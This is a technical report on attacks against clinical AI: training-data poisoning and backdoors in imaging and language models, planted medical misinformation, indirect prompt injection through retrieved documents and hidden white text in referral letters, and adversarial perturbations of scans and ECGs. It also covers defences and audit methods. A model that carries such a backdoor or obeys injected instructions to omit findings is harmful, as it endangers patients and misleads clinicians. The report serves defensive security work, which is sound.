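Poisoning can have three effects, some easier for a tester to notice than others. *General degradation* makes the model worse for everyone. If someone assigns random diagnoses to a large share of the training scans, accuracy will probably fall on any ordinary test, and the developer won't release the model. *Targeted errors* affect one kind of case. Suppose women over 80 make up 1% of the test patients, and poisoning raises the model's error rate for them from 10% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points, but a table of results by age and sex would show the problem. A *backdoor* makes the model err only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan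 or an odd phrase in a note. Breaking results down by patient group won't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger is more common in one of those groups.

### Ways into the training data

Hospital staff are the most obvious route for poisoning a clinical model's training data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a threat analysis based on 41 earlier studies, lists radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who could insert bad records as part of their normal work. None of them needs access to the model's code or to the computers that train it. Someone who labels data can change the diagnosis attached to a scan without altering the scan itself.

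Language models also learn from public web pages, which outsiders can edit or create. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would make up about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

A hospital that buys a dataset may not know who labelled it, and a checksum can't show whether the seller's contractors did so honestly.

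A pretrained model may already contain a backdoor when a hospital downloads it, and an attacker can also tamper with the weights directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false biomedical facts into a language model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The model maintained its performance on other biomedical tasks.

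Some clinical tools retrain on feedback from their users. The feedback datasets are small, so one person can contribute a large share. Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an insider adds 100 to 200 biased examples to the 1,000 to 5,000 that a hospital uses to adapt a language model.

Without any access to a model's training, attackers can also plant false documents for it to retrieve when it answers a question. In federated learning, a partner hospital can send a malicious model update directly.

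### Why a backdoor passes validation

The one-parameter sepsis model from the start of this report can show how a backdoor forms. Give it a second input, t, which is 1 if the patient's note contains a certain odd phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and a second parameter, v, which starts at 0:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wx + vt)))

Suppose training has set w to 0.8. A patient with x = 4 then gets a confidence of 0.96. The attacker adds records of similar patients whose notes contain the phrase and labels them "no sepsis".

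The gradient for v is (p − y) × t. In a clean record t is 0, so the gradient is 0 and v doesn't change. Every poisoned record lowers v, the first by 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.096. If the clean records keep w at 0.8, about 140 poisoned records bring v down to −5.4. The model then gives a septic patient a confidence of only 0.10 if the phrase is in the note, while its answers for patients whose notes lack the phrase stay the same.

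In this toy model, clean data cannot dilute the attack because it never contains the trigger phrase. Real networks have no parameter reserved for the trigger, so clean records can alter what the network learned from the poisoned ones. Experiments are needed to measure how much.

Ordinary validation is poor at detecting such a fault. Suppose the trigger appears in 10 of 10,000 test cases and works in nine of them. The model then makes at most nine additional errors, which lowers its accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage points. If the model is right about 90% of the time, chance alone typically moves its score on a test set of that size by about 0.3 points, so nobody would notice the drop.

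Many test sets would not contain the trigger. Testing on a held-out part of the poisoned dataset can be even worse, because the triggered cases will carry the attacker's labels, so the backdoor's errors will count as correct answers.

Souly and colleagues describe a backdoor with three measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs containing something similar to the trigger on which the model behaves normally. When near-trigger accuracy is high, a tester who guesses the trigger almost correctly will usually see only normal behaviour.

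### Medical misinformation in training text

An attacker who only wants a language model to spread a false claim can poison its training data without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated such an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text that includes biomedical papers.

Researchers used AI to write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours, Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, an article on the news site Futurism. In one experiment, they replaced one million of a model's 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles and cost US$5, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

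How much that figure matters depends on the starting rate and on whether the rise is relative or in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers to 10% of questions, a relative rise of 4.8% would bring that to about 10.5%, and a rise of 4.8 points to 14.8%. Both fall far short of the Futurism headline's claim that the "whole thing becomes compromised", though even a small rise could affect many patients if the model is widely used.

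The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, according to the technology site TechSpot. The site also reports that neither carefully worded prompts nor further training to follow instructions repaired them. A benchmark that covers all of medicine probably has few questions about any one vaccine, so a developer worried about a particular falsehood needs to test the model for it directly.

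The wording of those questions also affects the answers. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of medical claims in openly available training text, asked several models whether there was any evidence that vaccines contain microchips, and all of them denied it. When asked "How do vaccines contain microchips?", two of them gave technical-sounding explanations.

An attacker could get false articles into the training data by putting them online shortly before a developer's program is due to copy the site. NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the researchers work, says the team also showed how to hide such articles in a web page's code, where human visitors would not see them. One fabricated study concerned the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

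Writing the articles is cheap even for a much larger training set. Poisoning the same 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token set would take 100 million tokens, or about 200,000 articles, which would cost $500 at the study's price. Getting the articles past the developer's filters is harder than writing them.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a program that checks the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The program picks out the medical terms in an answer, identifies the relationship stated between them, and flags the answer if that relationship isn't in the graph.

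The check caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that are right, was 85.7%, which implies that about one in five flags was a false alarm.

A larger share of the check's flags would be false alarms in a hospital, where most answers are harmless. If half the test content was harmful, a precision of 80% means the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless content. At that rate, if only 1% of the hospital's answers were harmful, about one flag in 25 would be right.

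The check works on any language model, whether or not its errors come from poisoning. NYU Langone says it runs in near-real time on consumer hardware. But it can compare claims with the graph only if they fit its format. It might catch a wrong drug for a disease but miss an answer that leaves out an urgent warning. It may also reject a correct finding that is too new to be in the graph.

### The 250-document study

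Alber and colleagues give the size of their attack as a share of the training data, which suggests that larger datasets are safer. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of them into the training data at random and trained models from scratch.

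The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and larger models were trained on more text, as is usual. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They used three poison counts and three random starting points for each combination of model size and text amount, for a total of 72 models.

To measure success, they compared the perplexity of each model's text, a measure of how unpredictable it is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every size of model, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so training the largest model on more than twenty times as much clean data did not protect it.

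Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result with smaller numbers. When the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the language switch, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted a formula to these results:

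success rate = (2 / n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an attack on a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples to succeed at the same rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data equally well.

Other training choices changed the number of poisoned examples needed much more. At the smallest learning rate tested, meaning the smallest adjustment after each example, an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed about 90 poisoned examples to succeed 80% of the time. At the largest, it needed 20. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one set of experiments, and the more important finding is that dataset size mattered little.

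It is less clear whether such a backdoor would survive until patients encounter it. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Training the models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, almost eliminated it in one model, and about 100 such examples brought it below 30% in another. A real defender would not know the planted behaviour, so they could not train against it this directly. Souly and colleagues do not claim to have demonstrated an attack that works from start to finish, but they cite work by Hubinger and others in which backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models.

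Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach a model. A backdoor that makes a model understate the urgency of chest pain in otherwise sensible prose might need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number grows with the complexity of the behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that the share of poisoned text does matter when the attacker wants to spread a false belief. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, models' tendency to repeat debunked medical claims correlated more closely with the percentage of documents that supported the claim than with their number. The correlation comes from only a few models, but it makes sense. Clean training text includes accurate documents that contradict a false claim about vaccines, but it has nothing to counteract a made-up trigger, which never appears in it.

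### Does the count apply to scans?

Abtahi and colleagues claim, much more broadly, that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI regardless of dataset size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They apply this claim to networks that analyze scans as well as to language models.

The evidence they cite is weaker than that. They ran no experiments, and the studies they rely on took place under laboratory conditions. For two of their rows on language models, they cite papers that never tested how attack success changes with the mix of clean and poisoned data, as Souly and colleagues point out. The range also fits the 250-document study poorly, since 100 documents failed in pretraining and fewer than 100 examples were enough in fine-tuning.

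For medical imaging, Abtahi and colleagues give 100 to 500 altered images and attack success rates of 70% to 95%. They say the underlying tests used variants of CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of everyday photographs, and "some medical imaging datasets", but they give no separate result for the medical ones. A hospital therefore can't use these figures to estimate how many altered X-rays would plant a backdoor in its own model.

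One proposed explanation for the supposed constant is repetition. If training makes three to five passes through the data, the model sees 250 poisoned samples 750 to 1,250 times, but it also sees every clean record three to five times, so the ratio does not change. A better explanation, suggested by the toy sepsis model, is that clean records have little effect on what a model learns about a feature they never contain.

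If that is right, something similar could well happen with images, though the number of poisoned samples needed would probably differ. A language model learns from every token it predicts, so 250 documents with at least 400 random tokens each provide at least 100,000 training examples of gibberish. A scan with one diagnosis provides only one example per pass through the training data, which would make an imaging model harder to poison. However, an image network can easily learn a bright square that always appears in the same place, which would make the attack easier. The developer may also remove a small trigger by shrinking or cropping the scans before training.

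A developer can measure how many poisoned scans it takes to compromise its own model. It adds a harmless trigger to 25, 100, 250 and 1,000 scans in separate copies of the training data, changes those scans' labels, trains a model on each copy and records the three measures described earlier. Repeating the test with half the clean data shows whether the effect depends on the number or the share of poisoned scans. No one should use the resulting models for patients.

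### How long poisoning might go unnoticed

Abtahi and colleagues estimate in their abstract that poisoning would take 6 to 12 months to detect. They acknowledge that this figure is expert judgement and isn't based on any known attack. They derived it from eight hypothetical scenarios, including a poisoned pneumonia model, a biased system for allocating organs and a backdoor in a commercial model that hundreds of hospitals use.

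The scenarios do not match the headline figure very well. Only two of the eight have estimates of 6 to 12 months. One has 3 to 6 months, four have more than a year, and the organ-allocation scenario has 3 to 5 years. In their conclusion, Abtahi and colleagues write that detection often takes 12 to 24 months or longer. They also grade their confidence in each scenario, reserving "high" for those that health-care experiments directly support. None of the eight is graded high, and three are graded low.

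It is still plausible that poisoning could go unnoticed for a long time, since a model with a backdoor can pass validation and its errors look like ordinary mistakes. But a hospital should not plan around a particular number of months.

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law makes detection harder. In one of their scenarios, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit a health system's clinics over 12 to 18 months and report scripted symptoms. AI scribes, programs that write up consultations, enter the false histories into the records, and the health system later trains its models on those records. The recruits would cost $20,000 to $200,000.

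Someone would have to compare visits across many patients to spot the scheme. Abtahi and colleagues say most hospitals avoid such comparisons because they fear breaking HIPAA or the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A hospital may also think it needs evidence of wrongdoing before it searches, although only the search could provide that evidence.

Abtahi and colleagues concede that these difficulties are "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". HIPAA and the GDPR both allow organisations to process data for health-care operations and legitimate security purposes. HIPAA's Security Rule also requires hospitals to analyse risks to the integrity of their data, which gives them a reason to look for poisoned records. The GDPR restricts automated decisions that significantly affect people, but leaving a suspicious record out of a training set arguably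 has no such effect on the patient.

Poisoning is harder to detect when the evidence is spread across organisations. If 50 hospitals each hold five poisoned records, each may have too few to notice a pattern, and pooling identifiable records to find one requires agreements that take time to negotiate. Hospitals can prepare by agreeing in advance who may search the training data, what signs they may look for and which identifiers must be removed first.

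The scenario is rather far-fetched. Its inventors have low confidence in it and say it has no precedent. An attacker would have to rely on hundreds of paid strangers keeping quiet for more than a year, although one staff member with access to the labels could do similar damage alone.

### What a random audit would find

An obvious way to look for poisoned records is to have experts review a random sample. If a share s of the records is poisoned, the chance that a sample of n records contains at least one is

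1 − (1 − s)^n

With 250 poisoned records in a million, s is 0.025%. A review of 1,000 records has a 22% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, the hospital must review about 12,000.

| Size of dataset | Share poisoned by 250 records | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | Over 99.9% | About 120 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 92% | About 1,200 |
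| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 22% | About 12,000 |

If an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned records regardless of dataset size, a larger dataset does not prevent the attack and takes much more work to audit.

Reviewers may not recognise a poisoned record even when the sample includes one. A radiologist who sees a scan with a faint shadow labelled "normal" may assume that a colleague made an honest mistake. If reviewers recognise a poisoned record only half the time, the sample has to double to about 24,000.

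Dividing the sample evenly among contributors does not by itself reduce the number of records the hospital has to check. Suppose 200 people each supplied 5,000 of the million records, and one of them supplied all 250 poisoned ones. Then 5% of that person's records are poisoned, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But the hospital does not know whom to check, so it would have to sample 59 records from each of the 200 people, or 11,800 in total. It can check fewer if it has a reason to suspect someone, such as a contributor whose labels differ from everyone else's.

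### Finding and removing poisoned records

Provenance records are the most useful protection, although they do not prevent poisoning. They show who created and labelled each record, when, and where it came from. A reviewer who finds one poisoned record among a million can use them to identify the account that supplied it and find everything else from that account. Without them, the reviewer would have to search the whole dataset for any others. This tracing is unreliable when people share logins, and impossible when a purchased dataset comes with no history.

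Outlier filters flag records that don't fit the rest. One version trains a model on part of the data and uses it to check the labels in the other part. In a hypothetical dataset of a million scans, 250 are poisoned and 20,000 have accidental labelling mistakes. If the filter flags all of these and nothing else, only about 1% of the flagged scans are poisoned. That is about 50 times the share in the whole dataset, so a reviewer would need to check about 240 flagged scans, instead of 12,000 random ones, for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

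Flagged records should not be deleted automatically, because the records of patients with rare diseases also look unusual and the model needs to learn from them. How well a filter works also depends on the attacker's method. A filter for improbable text would probably remove the gibberish in the 250-document study easily, but the fluent articles that Alber and colleagues generated would be much harder to tell from real ones.

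In a trigger search, a tester with white-box access to the finished model looks for a small change that pushes nearly every scan towards the same answer, such as a patch that makes the model miss pneumonia in any patient. A very small patch with such a general effect is suspicious. The search can find a trigger that nobody has seen, but it works best if the tester has guessed the trigger's form correctly. If the trigger is a natural feature, such as the image style of one scanner or the phrasing that one group of patients tends to use, there may be no patch to find. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model has no hidden trigger.

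Comparing a model with its older versions can reveal a change that overall accuracy does not show. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several versions, or models from different vendors, side by side and investigating cases where they disagree. Ordinary disagreements would outnumber the suspicious ones. If two versions ordinarily differ on 3% of 10,000 scans and a backdoor adds nine disagreements, staff would have 309 cases to examine and could pick out the nine only if they had something visible in common.

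The comparison fails altogether if the older version learned from the same poisoned data, or if the attacker has not yet used the trigger. Abtahi and colleagues, some of whom developed the disagreement method, acknowledge that no one has validated it for clinical use or measured how many alarms it would raise. Keeping old versions costs little, so the comparison is worth making after each retraining, but a hospital should not rely on it.

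Once someone has found the poison, the surest remedy is for the developer to discard the affected weights and retrain on a copy of the dataset from before the tampering. Continuing to train the poisoned model on clean data takes less computation but is less reliable. It nearly eliminated a backdoor in one experiment by Souly and colleagues but only weakened one in others.

It is hard to know which copy of the data is clean. If the tampering began 18 months ago, a backup from a year ago contains it, and a backup from before the tampering lacks at least 18 months of legitimate patients. With good provenance records, the developer can keep those patients and remove only the suspect account's contributions. If the model was built on a pretrained network, the developer also has to consider whether the backdoor came from that network, because cleaning the hospital's own data would not remove it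 then. If the trigger is known, the developer should test the retrained model with it.

### Documents a model retrieves

Many clinical assistants search a library of guidelines, articles or notes for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt of a language model, which uses them to write an answer. An attacker who can add a document to that library does not need to influence the model's training. One false document may be enough to corrupt an answer if the search ranks it highly for that question.

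A poisoned document may contain a false fact, such as a dose limit ten times too high, which the model repeats, citing the document. It may instead contain instructions to the model, for example to leave a certain drug interaction out of its answer. These instructions could be in a web page or a patient's note. Security researchers call this attack *indirect prompt injection*. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes it as often a more pressing risk than training-data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act on a user's behalf.

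That seems right for most hospitals. They rarely train a language model from scratch, but they may well connect one to a shared folder that hundreds of people can edit. A poisoned document in that folder takes effect as soon as the search tool indexes it. The attack is also much easier to undo than poisoned training data, because deleting the document removes its influence on later answers, while deleting a training record does not.

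Testing is fairly simple. In a separate copy of the system, the tester adds one document containing a harmless invented fact, asks 100 questions to which the fact is relevant, and counts how many answers repeat it. The tester then removes the document and asks the questions again, to make sure that the document caused those answers. A second test replaces the fact with a harmless instruction, such as to end every answer with a particular word.

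The main protection is to control who can add to the library and to record each document's source and every change. A hospital can't control who publishes on the open web, so a tool that searches it should at least be restricted to sites the hospital has approved. Patient notes are harder to protect because the assistant needs to read them and many people write in them. Developers can limit the damage by preventing the assistant from placing orders or sending messages without a clinician's approval, and by showing the source passage next to each claim so the clinician can check it.

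## Altering inputs so that a clinical model errs

A small, deliberate change to an input, called an adversarial perturbation, can make a clinical model give a wrong answer even if the model learned from clean data and passed validation. Unlike a backdoor trigger, an adversarial perturbation works on a model nobody has tampered with, so auditing the training records cannot prevent it.

### Why tiny changes add up

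A linear model shows the mechanism. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a scan by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit, which it converts into a probability. The attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by an amount e and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by e. All the changes then push the logit in the same direction:

shift in logit = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

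Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average absolute size of 0.02 (the numbers are invented). The absolute weights add up to 200, so an e of 0.01 shifts the logit by 2. If the logit rises from −1 to 1, the predicted probability of disease rises from 27% to 73%, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its effects on the logit mostly cancel out. If all the weights are equally large and each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the logit typically moves by about 0.02, a hundredth as much as in the attack. A model that is accurate on noisy scans may therefore still be easy to attack.

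### Finding the change in a neural network

In a neural network, an attacker with white-box access uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel in place of the weights. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step:

altered scan = scan + e × sign(gradient)

For the linear model, this is the most damaging change possible within the limit e. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the pixels change, so one large step can miss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats the method in small steps:

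1. The attacker computes the gradient for the current version of the scan.
2. Each pixel moves by a small step in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Any pixel now more than e from its original value goes back to that limit.
4. The attacker repeats these steps, often 20 times or more.

With an e of 0.01 and steps of 0.002, a pixel that starts at 0.500 can reach 0.510 after five steps. If its gradient then changes sign, later steps move it back down.

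### Attacks without the model's parameters

An attacker who cannot compute the target model's gradients can train or download a similar model, use PGD on this substitute to alter a scan, and send the altered scan to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to share weaknesses. The attacker doesn't need to send the target any practice queries, so a hospital that counts queries would see nothing unusual.

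Other attacks rely on querying the model. Chang and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks from decision-based ones, in which the attacker sees only a label. With scores, the attacker can make one pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and see how the score changes. Doing this for every pixel in a 10,000-pixel scan takes 20,000 queries, so attackers usually change many pixels at once.

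An attacker who sees only the model's labels can start from another scan that already gets the desired wrong label and blend it with the target scan. By halving the range of possible blends with each query, the attacker can find where the label flips in ten queries, to within 0.1% of the distance between the two scans. The attacker then tries small changes to the blend, keeping those that bring it closer to the target scan without losing the wrong label. These attacks take many queries with nearly identical images, which a hospital can detect if it logs the inputs.

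### From skin photographs to billing codes

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) tested these methods on three image classifiers: one for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in skin images. The PGD attack took 20 steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.02. The table gives each model's accuracy.

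| Input | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD with white-box access | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD transferred from a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch transferred from a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The substitutes had the same architecture as their targets, which favoured the attacker. The patches were visible, but a single pattern worked on any image of its type, so an attacker could in principle stick one on a camera lens. The last row shows that the adversarial patches did more than cover part of the picture. In that row, the chest X-ray model's accuracy is misleading. The model was right 92.1% of the time with ordinary patches, but its AUC was only 0.54, presumably because most of the X-rays showed no collapsed lung.

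In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a follow-up article for policymakers, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) shifted the focus from scans to financial incentives. They argued that US health care already rewarded people for shaping data to get the answer they wanted from an algorithm. Insurers use automated systems to screen claims, and some providers choose billing codes that pay more than the code for the service they performed. Not all of this is fraud. The Endocrine Society, for instance, advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably reject that combination, and to list the component diseases instead. Software could search for such combinations automatically.

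The article reported that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. Finlayson wrote in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) that attacks on imaging systems were not very realistic at the time, because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) still describes malicious use as a theoretical possibility.

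The billing argument is more convincing than the imaging scenarios because the people who choose the codes already have access and a motive. It also applies to models that use health records. *SurvAttack* (2024) presents a black-box attack on models that rank patients by how urgent their risk is. The attack makes subtle, clinically plausible changes to a patient's record. Records have no equivalent to the size of a pixel change, so a tester has to decide which edits a clinician would accept as normal.

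### What a robustness figure measures

A robustness figure depends on the attack method as well as the perturbation size, so a useful report names the method and gives accuracy at several sizes. For example, a hypothetical model might classify 90% of unaltered scans correctly, but only 60% at a perturbation size (e) of 0.005, 15% at 0.01 and 0% at 0.03. A tester who used only FGSM might have measured 70% at 0.01, which would overstate the model's robustness.

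Pal and colleagues attacked three types of network using chest X-rays, first on a single condition, atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), and then on 15 categories at once. The table gives the AUC, so a lower figure means a more effective attack. The last column shows results for their own method.

| Task and network | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | Diffusion attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis, DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
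| Atelectasis, ResNet | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis, EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 15 categories, DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 15 categories, ResNet | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 15 categories, EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM when both have the same limit, but it did less in three of the six rows. The two attacks evidently changed the images by different amounts, because the FGSM images had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.52 and the PGD images 0.81. A strong white-box attack can also push the AUC far below 0.5 by making diseased scans score lower than healthy ones, as the 2018 experiments did. The ResNet's AUC of 0.75 under PGD is therefore more likely to reflect a weak attack than a robust model.

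A tester can check for a weak attack in several ways. Accuracy should fall to zero as e grows, because with a large enough e the attacker could replace the scan. More steps should not make the attack weaker. If a transferred attack does more damage than a white-box one, the model's gradients are probably a poor guide for the attack. Some defences work only by disrupting the gradients, and the 2018 paper cites an analysis that quickly broke several of them.

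An attack's success rate should be calculated only on images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Pal and colleagues count a success whenever the prediction differs from the true label, so they also count mistakes the model was already making. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) combines altered-input and privacy tests in one automated audit, and the same checks apply there.

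### Changes that look like medicine

Pal and colleagues designed their attack to avoid the speckled noise that pixel attacks can leave. A frozen image generator adds noise to a compressed version of the scan, then reconstructs the scan from it, guided by a short text prompt. The attacker adjusts how the software encodes the prompt until the reconstructed scan fools the classifier. The altered scans had a structural similarity of 0.91 to the originals.

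A clinician gave the same diagnosis before and after alteration for 95.9% of the atelectasis scans but only 73.8% of the scans in the 15-category task. Where the clinician's diagnosis changed, the attack may have changed the apparent disease, so the model's new answer may not have been a mistake.

The same difficulty affects an attack on electrocardiograms (ECGs). In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) computed one smooth waveform that could be added to any patient's ECG, limited to 0.1 millivolts in some leads and 0.2 in others. Adding it changed the answer for 82% of recordings on the network used to design it, 58% on a second type of network and 31% on a third. On two other ECG collections, the rates were 29% and 35%. These drops suggest that the near-perfect transfer in the 2018 retinal test depended heavily on the attacker having the right architecture.

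In 90% of the successful attacks, the model diagnosed a heart attack. The added waveform imitates ST elevation, a raised segment of the ECG trace that doctors look for when diagnosing a heart attack, and its height is close to the thresholds they use. Jia and Liao present this as a way to deceive the cardiologist as well as the model. But if a cardiologist would also see a heart attack, the experiment mainly shows that someone can forge an ECG and provides little evidence of a weakness specific to the model.

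### Models that answer questions about scans

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in text. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, attacked six of them using 1,000 medical images and no access to the models' parameters. They used another program to find the diagnostically important region and changed only patches of the background. They adjusted these patches until four public image encoders produced similar embeddings for the medical image and a blank image with a false diagnosis written on it.

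A language model judged how well each attack altered the diagnosis while keeping the answer plausible. With changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range, the attack scored 0.43 out of 1 on the general model Qwen2.5-VL, 0.33 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.25 on the medical model MedVLM-R1. The scores rose to 0.74, 0.48 and 0.39 with changes of up to 16/255, or about 6%.

These scores are not the percentage of patients misdiagnosed. A tester also needs the judge's scores for the unaltered images, because such models misread some scans without any attack. Still, the scores rose with perturbation size, which suggests that the alterations had an effect. The attack was developed on public substitute models and transferred to a commercial one.

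Vision-language models, like other language models, are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, described earlier for retrieved documents. A model receives the clinician's request and the patient's documents as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish which words are instructions. An attacker could put white text on the white background of a referral letter, or faint lettering in the margin of a scan, telling the model to report no abnormality. Lettering in a scan is harder to exploit because the model must first read it correctly. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested malicious instructions in disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment tasks and found both open and proprietary models vulnerable.

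The harmless-instruction test for retrieved documents also works here, with the instruction placed in ordinary type, in white type and inside an image in turn. Software can remove white text by converting each page to an image and extracting only the text a person could see. Faint lettering in a medical scan is harder to remove because scans also contain legitimate markings, such as labels showing the left side of the body.

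### Who could alter the image

A scan may pass from the scanner to a workstation, an image archive, a gateway and a vendor's cloud service before it reaches the model. A technician, an archive administrator or a criminal who has broken into the archive might be able to change it on the way. In telemedicine, the patient may take and upload the picture. Someone who photographs a mole can influence the result without editing the file, by choosing the angle or sending the most favourable of several shots.

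Most criminals would not need to perturb a scan, because anyone who can replace the file could send another patient's scan instead. That takes no machine learning and fools any accurate model. An attacker who controls the connection might also be able to change the model's answer after it comes back.

The 2018 paper gives one reason to use a perturbation anyway. Retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images can be as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could detect a swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones, whereas a perturbed image still matches the patient. Finlayson adds that doctors who would hesitate to submit a false image might be comfortable rotating or selecting real ones. Perturbations are therefore most useful to an attacker when a model makes the decision and someone may later check whose image it is.

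A clinician is unlikely to notice the tampering but may still reach the right diagnosis. A clinician's own reading protects patients most when it covers every scan and comes before the model's output is shown. It protects them less if the model sets the order in which scans are read, and not at all if the model clears scans that no one else reads.

Image compression provides much less protection. In Pal and colleagues' 15-category test, the EfficientNet had an AUC of 0.80 on unaltered images. JPEG compression raised its AUC from 0.50 to 0.53 under PGD and from 0.44 to 0.46 under the team's own attack. An attacker who knows that the hospital compresses or shrinks its scans can also include that step when computing the perturbation.

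### Ordinary differences between scanners

Scans also vary because of the machine, the settings and the patient's position. This variation can affect every patient at a hospital, even though nobody chooses it to fool the model. In *CPR*, a separate study of ECG models (Jia and Liao, 2025), an undefended model had an F1 score of 0.80 on unaltered recordings from the collection it was trained on, 0.53 when those recordings were attacked, and 0.55 on unaltered recordings from a different collection. Moving to new data lowered the score about as much as the attack did, although differences in how the two collections label diagnoses may explain part of the drop.

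A hospital needs to test separately for errors caused by ordinary differences between scanners and errors caused by an attacker. Testing on ordinary scans from each machine measures the model's accuracy under typical differences, but not under the worst change an attacker can find. Poor accuracy under attack also doesn't mean that a new scanner will cause errors. Pal and colleagues describe their altered scans as plausible radiographic variation, but the attacker selected them because the model failed on them, so they can't show how often real variation causes errors. Finlayson considered changes between datasets a more pressing concern than adversarial attacks. That still seems right for a hospital that reads its own scans and where no one profits from a wrong answer.

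### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model as it learns and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. If each attack takes ten gradient steps, training takes roughly eleven times the computation. In the linear model, the method discourages large numbers of small weights, because the attacker's shift depends on their sum. The model may lose accuracy if those weights carried real diagnostic information.

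The *CPR* study compared several defences against a smooth ECG perturbation:

| Defence | F1, unaltered | F1, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Smoothing the signal | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| A denoising defence, CardioDefense | 0.801 | 0.384 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training | 0.795 | 0.712 |
| The study's own method, CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 |

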